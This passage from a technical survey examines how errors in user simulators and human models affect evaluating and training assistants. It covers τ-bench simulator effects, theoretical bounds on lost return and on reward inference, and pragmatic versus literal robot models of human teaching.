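The choice of simulator can affect measured performance as much as the choice of agent. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer changed the same agent's success rate on the retail tasks by nearly nine percentage points. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the experiment also showed that simulators represented some demographic and dialect groups less faithfully than others. An assistant could therefore appear to serve all groups equally well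 in simulation but serve some of them badly in practice.

The measure of success also needs checking, because people judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures to be successful, and a third of those it counted as successes to be failures or only partial successes. Even a perfect simulator could not correct this. Replacing the database check with the simulator's ratings would introduce other errors, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and its answers indicated more willingness to use the agent again.

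Simulators have done better at judging in other settings. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which contains 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, simulators given a profile of the user reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments of assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* later found that its trained simulators agreed with people better than prompted ones did when rating the same conversations. This later test measures how well a simulator judges conversations that people have already had, which is easier than taking part in new ones.

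### Why a good training partner can score badly

UserLM-8B was trained on the users' side of WildChat conversations, like the simulator that produced Suh and colleagues' best assistant. Yet it scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below many language models that were just told to play a customer.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. WildChat users bring their own requests to a general chatbot, while a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions and use only the names and order numbers provided. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It also averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's difficulty in following complex instructions, so the lower success rate doesn't mean the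 test was more realistic.

Size alone is a less convincing explanation. UserLM-8B has 8 billion parameters, but Suh and colleagues had trained a good assistant with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, and a prompted Qwen model of that size scored 69.5 on τ-bench. Small models can evidently do better than UserLM-8B on these tasks, though a larger model fine-tuned on the same conversations might follow the instructions more reliably.

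The index also gives equal weight to traits that may matter unequally in training. UserLM-8B had the third-highest score for error reaction, and an assistant may learn to give better answers by training with users who object to bad ones. But this score counts words associated with frustration or a change of plan anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

Instructions to behave more like a person had similarly mixed effects. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back, it became less excessively polite, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a set of 50 tasks. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, personas had slightly improved the trained assistant. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things in different domains. Suh and colleagues left training on τ-bench to future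 work, so nobody knows whether a simulator with a high index would also train a better customer-service agent.

### Deciding whether to trust a stand-in

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Combined with the lessons from Overcooked, this gives a practical procedure:

1. Decide which assistants to compare, for which users and tasks, and how large a difference would change the choice. Check that the measure of success matches what those users consider success.
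2. List the data, method and underlying model behind each assistant's training partner and behind the proposed test partner. If they are closely related, choose another test partner.
3. Test every assistant with the same set of several unrelated partners. If the order changes from one partner to another, do not rely on any single ranking.
4. Write unit tests for rare situations with an obvious right response, and report the results separately from the average.
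5. Have people use at least two of the assistants on a sample that includes every domain and both easy and hard tasks. With 495 conversations per assistant and success rates near 65 percent, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is about six percentage points, so a smaller study can confirm only large differences.
6. If people and the test partners agree on the order, use those partners for further comparisons of similar assistants with similar users. Repeat the human check when either changes. If they disagree, go by the results with people, and if the human results are too uncertain to tell, claim only that one assistant did better in simulation.

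## How errors in the human model become errors in the help

A study with people can show that an assistant helps less than it should, but only after developers have built it. Researchers have also tried to prove in advance how much a given error in the human model can reduce an assistant's helpfulness. Their guarantees are too weak to certify the assistants described so far, but the proofs help show which errors make an assistant less helpful.

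### A limit on the difference in return

Suppose that the human model's action probabilities differ from the person's by at most ε in total variation, in every situation and for every goal. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. For example, if a person cooperates 20 percent of the time and the model predicts 40 percent, the total variation is 0.2. Suppose also that the task lasts T steps and the reward at each step lies between 0 and R_max.

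Now imagine two games with the same assistant and the same luck, one played by the person and the other by the model. A technique called coupling links the random choices of the two players. As long as the games have been identical, the next human actions differ with probability at most ε. The games have therefore separated by step t with probability at most tε. They earn the same rewards until they separate, and afterwards they differ by at most R_max per step. Adding up the expected differences gives

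|J(person, assistant) − J(model, assistant)| ≤ ε R_max (1 + 2 + … + T) = ε R_max T(T + 1)/2.

This limit, Δ, applies to any assistant, including one with a memory. An assistant trained as the best response to the model scores at most Δ less with the person than with the model. The ideal assistant for this person likewise scores at most Δ less with the model than with the person, and the trained assistant scores at least as high as the ideal one when both play with the model. The trained assistant therefore scores at most 2Δ less than the ideal one when both play with the person.

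A test game in Overcooked lasts 400 timesteps, so T(T + 1)/2 is 80,200 and the highest possible return is 400 R_max. At ε = 0.001, the return may differ by up to 20 percent of that maximum, and the best response may lose up to 40 percent. At ε = 0.01, the limit on the difference is 200 percent of the maximum, which is too loose to rule anything out.

Some of this excess comes from using tε to bound a probability, even though tε can exceed 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a more careful sum for policies that imitate an expert. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and in the worst case it ruins all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. This sum lowers the two limits on the difference from 20 to 18 percent and from 200 to 76 percent.

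Training with many partners gives a similar guarantee. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), which introduced the population method MEP, assumes that the person is close to at least one training partner. If the person's probability of taking each action is within a factor of 1 ± ε of that partner's, then over T steps the assistant earns at least (1 − ε)^T of the return it earned with the partner. For 400 steps, this lower bound is 67 percent when ε = 0.001 but only 2 percent when ε = 0.01.

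### From prediction error to ε

Researchers usually report cross-entropy, and Pinsker's inequality connects it to these limits through the KL divergence:

ε ≤ √(KL/2).

If the KL divergence is 0.1 nats (natural-log units) per step, ε can be as high as √0.05, or about 0.22. The two games could then separate after four or five steps on average. *OSIL* (2026), a paper on learning safe behavior from recordings, also combines coupling with Pinsker's inequality to compare the returns of two policies.

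Applying the inequality to the whole game at once gives a tighter bound. The KL divergences of successive steps add up, so after t steps the total variation between the two games is at most √(t × KL/2). The returns then stay within 20 percent of the maximum if the error is at most about 0.00045 nats per step. For comparison, adding search to the chess model Maia1900 improved its cross-entropy by 0.022, almost fifty times as much. Developers choose between human models based on differences far larger than the entire per-step error this guarantee allows.

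### Why the real loss is usually smaller, and when it isn't

The limit is reached only if a single unexpected action spoils everything that follows. In most kitchens, a cook who steps the wrong way loses a few timesteps and carries on. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes the corresponding problem for imitators, such as the builders that Laidlaw and colleagues cloned in Minecraft. An imitator that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can incur an extra cost of up to T²ε over T timesteps, and in some tasks the cost does grow this fast. If ε is instead the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, and one wrong action adds at most u to the cost once the expert takes over again, the total extra cost is at most uTε.

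The same reasoning applies to a human model. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and u = 5, the returns over 400 steps differ by at most 20 points, or 5 percent of the maximum. But u can be large. When the Overcooked planner wrongly expected its partner to step aside, both cooks could wait for the rest of the game.

The loss also depends on how much the person affects what happens. *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) bounds the loss for an assistant that has slightly misjudged what type of partner it has. The term in this bound that grows with the square of the task's effective length is multiplied by the partner's influence on the environment. That makes the term smaller for an assistant working in a separate part of a room from its partner, but not for a chatbot, because the user's replies are its whole environment.

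ε must also be small in the situations that the person and this particular assistant reach together, which is a harder condition to meet. Recordings of people working with each other do not cover all these situations, and training can steer the assistant towards ones where the human model is unrealistically helpful, as Yang and colleagues warned.

Ross and colleagues reduce the problem for imitators with an algorithm called DAgger. The current policy acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the policy is retrained with these answers added to the data. When mistakes are recoverable, the errors then grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. Carroll and colleagues propose the equivalent for a human model, which is to keep recording people as they work with the current assistant.

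### Inferring the wrong goal

In an assistance game, a wrong human model can also mislead the assistant about what the person wants. Suppose a person is heading for site A or site B, and the assistant notes whether each move leads directly towards A. Under the assistant's model, 80 percent of moves lead directly towards A if the person's goal is A, and 50 percent do if it is B. The real person has goal A but likes detours, so only 40 percent of their moves lead directly there.

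After ten moves, four of them direct, the model assigns these probabilities to the sequence:

- With goal A, 0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶ = 0.000026.
- With goal B, 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098.

Under the incorrect model, the sequence is 37 times as likely with goal B as with goal A, so an assistant that started with even odds now gives B a probability of 97 percent. A correct model gives the sequence a probability of 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ = 0.0012 under goal A, which puts the probability of A at 55 percent. An assistant with the correct model would still be uncertain and could keep watching, while the other would start helping with the wrong site.

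The mistake gets worse as the assistant watches for longer. After 20 moves in the same proportions, its confidence in B reaches 99.9 percent. The model treats every detour as further evidence against A, even though this person habitually takes detours.

Whether the error crosses a threshold matters more here than its size. Under this model, direct moves are evidence for A and detours are evidence for B, and the two balance when 66 percent of the moves are direct. If the person moves directly 70 percent of the time, the model is off by ten percentage points, but the assistant still eventually settles on A. If the person moves directly less than 66 percent of the time, the assistant settles on B.

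### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a human model must be for an assistant to infer the right reward. It describes the reward by one or more numbers, θ, and measures the squared distance between the true θ and the value that best explains the person's behavior under the model.

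Their worst-case result applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. However closely a person is required to match the model in every situation, some possible person meets that requirement and still leads the assistant to a badly wrong θ, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. In one of their examples, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The person prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around one high number. When they pick that number, the assistant concludes that they prefer high numbers. The interval is so narrow that overvaluing it barely changes the overall distribution of the person's choices.

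Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the peculiarity has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. They prove a more hopeful result under two conditions. One is that a single value of θ explains the person's behavior best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of any action, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Then, on average over possible recordings,

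squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

With plenty of data, the inferred θ fits the person's actions at least as well as the true θ does, but the difference in fit cannot exceed the KL divergence between the person and the model at the true θ. If this divergence is small and the fit worsens quickly on either side of the best value, the true θ must be close to the inferred one. For c = 2, the distance between them is at most 0.32 when the KL divergence is 0.1, and at most 0.03 when it is 0.001.

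The model only has to be accurate on average over the situations the person visits, which is a much weaker requirement than in the worst-case result. However, an assistant that acts alongside the person changes which situations the person visits.

Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. In Hong and colleagues' example of a small grid, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who goes up could then have a low or a high θ, and a small error in the model might determine which the assistant infers.

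They also derived limits for particular biases, and these can be very loose. For example, when a person discounts future rewards more steeply than the model assumes, with five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 in the model and 0.97 in the person, the formula allows a KL divergence of 500 nats. The guarantee can therefore be too loose to be useful even when the error it allows is proportional to the bias.

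The experiments were more encouraging than these formulas. Small differences between the model and the simulated person led to small errors in the inferred reward, both in three grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander. In the grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, the assistant had to infer where a pilot wanted to land.

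Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often crashed before moving far enough sideways. A policy trained to imitate all ten served as the true human policy. As the researchers mixed more of this policy into a nearly optimal human model, the inferred landing site became steadily more accurate. This test favored the theory because each new model moved straight towards the true policy, whereas a developer who improves a model may correct one error and introduce another.

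Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the assumptions. In most real cases, several reward functions explain the same behavior equally well. The numerical distance between two rewards can also mislead, since a tiny reward and its opposite are close together but rank every pair of policies in reverse order. Skalse and Abate therefore compare rewards by how they rank policies, and they allow any reward function. On this measure, if a human model varies continuously with the reward, as the Boltzmann-rational model does, it cannot guarantee a good inference when behavior departs from it even slightly. Arbitrarily small errors in the assumed discount factor can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. A wrong β does not change the inferred ranking, however, if the assistant knows the person's exact policy.

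When a person is nearly indifferent between two options, a small error in the human model can reverse the inferred preference. If one option is worth 0.001 more than the other and β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses it 50.025 percent of the time, so an error of a twentieth of a percentage point can be enough. The person loses almost nothing if the assistant gets that same choice wrong, but could lose more if the assistant applies the inferred preference where the stakes are higher.

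The two papers are compatible because they allow different sets of goals. In Hong and colleagues' grid worlds, the assistant chose among 64 values of a single number. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance may restore a guarantee, provided the true one is not ruled out. Knowing what kinds of goals a person might have therefore gives designers some protection, even if their model of the person's behavior is imperfect.

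### People who act in order to be understood

So far, the person's behavior has depended only on the situation and the goal. But people who know that an assistant is watching may choose actions that make their goal clear. Researchers call such a person pedagogic and an assistant that expects this behavior pragmatic. A literal person ignores what the assistant might infer, and a literal assistant expects a literal person.

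Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, keep the Boltzmann formula but let the value of an action depend on the robot's current belief, b:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

This makes the calculation circular, because the value of the person's action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on how likely the person would be to choose that action given each possible goal. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task and look for values and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

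In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot's guess is that they are making salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to revise its guess. A pragmatic robot infers from the same wait that the person doesn't want salad, because they would have used the turn to add spinach, so it helps to make soup.

With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and its pedagogic partner cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the literal pair. At β = 1, where the person's choices are much more random, the rates were 29 and 24 percent. These rates were calculated for a person who behaved exactly as the robot assumed.

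More than one interpretation can be consistent. If a person can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, the blue button could mean the red object as long as the person and the agent both expect it to. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, which the equations alone do not select.

The block-building example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how much depends on the person's expectations of the robot. The robot's belief in shape A starts at 0.3, and the next block can go at the side or on top. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Suppose the person expects a literal robot that chooses its reply with Boltzmann probabilities at β = 1. The table gives the expected score for the person's block and the robot's next one.

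| Person's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.08 | 1.76 |

What the robot can infer from a person's action depends on how that person expects the robot to behave. Someone who wants B does better with the block on top, because it makes the robot's next move more reliable. A highly rational person would therefore place a block at the side only if they wanted A. But if the person expects the literal robot never to slip, both moves score 0 for A and 2 for B. The person then has no reason to prefer either move, and the robot can't infer the goal from a block at the side.

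Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough when every goal has its own signals and signaling carries no penalty. The robot can then compute its interpretation about as quickly as it could plan if it already knew the goal. They tested the method only in calculations, without human participants.

### What happens if the person is not teaching

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that a pragmatic robot with a literal person never does better than any of the other three pairings. A literal robot is by definition the best response to a literal person, so a pragmatic robot can do no better with that person. The literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the proof assumes that teaching is an improvement.

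Which robot is better to build depends on how many people are pedagogic. In the block example, suppose A is the goal in 30 percent of games. A literal robot always completes B, so it is right in 70 percent of games with either kind of person. A pragmatic robot is always right with a pedagogic person. With a literal person, it misreads half of the games in which the goal is B, so it is right in 65 percent of all games. The pragmatic robot therefore does better overall than the literal one if more than one person in seven is pedagogic.

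Real people may fit neither the literal nor the pedagogic model. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who moved through a grid where some tile colors were safe and others lost them points. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the safe colors slightly more accurately than the pragmatic one, though not significantly so. The literal model also fit 30 percent of the people trying to teach better than the pedagogic model did. Simulating this mix of literal and pedagogic people lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 percent, which was not enough to explain its lower accuracy with real people.

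A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behavior predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the pragmatic robot inferred the safe colors no more accurately with it. Milli and Dragan explain how this is possible with nine observations of three actions, X, Y and Z. People with goal 1 took X twice and Y once, and people with goal 2 took Y twice and Z four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. The other reverses the frequencies of Y and Z for goal 2, which makes the observed actions a quarter as probable. Yet it gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model. (The paper's formula for the first figure has an exponent of 3 where its own data require 2.)

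The worse predictor scores better here because two errors cancel. Both models start with equal odds for each goal, but goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations. With the correct starting odds, the better predictor scores 0.148 and the worse one 0.128. Even then, a model can improve its cross-entropy by better predicting actions that are equally common under every goal, such as waiting, without getting better at telling the goals apart. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting human models directly to how well they identify the goal, but warn that the calculation is harder because it has to consider every goal at once.
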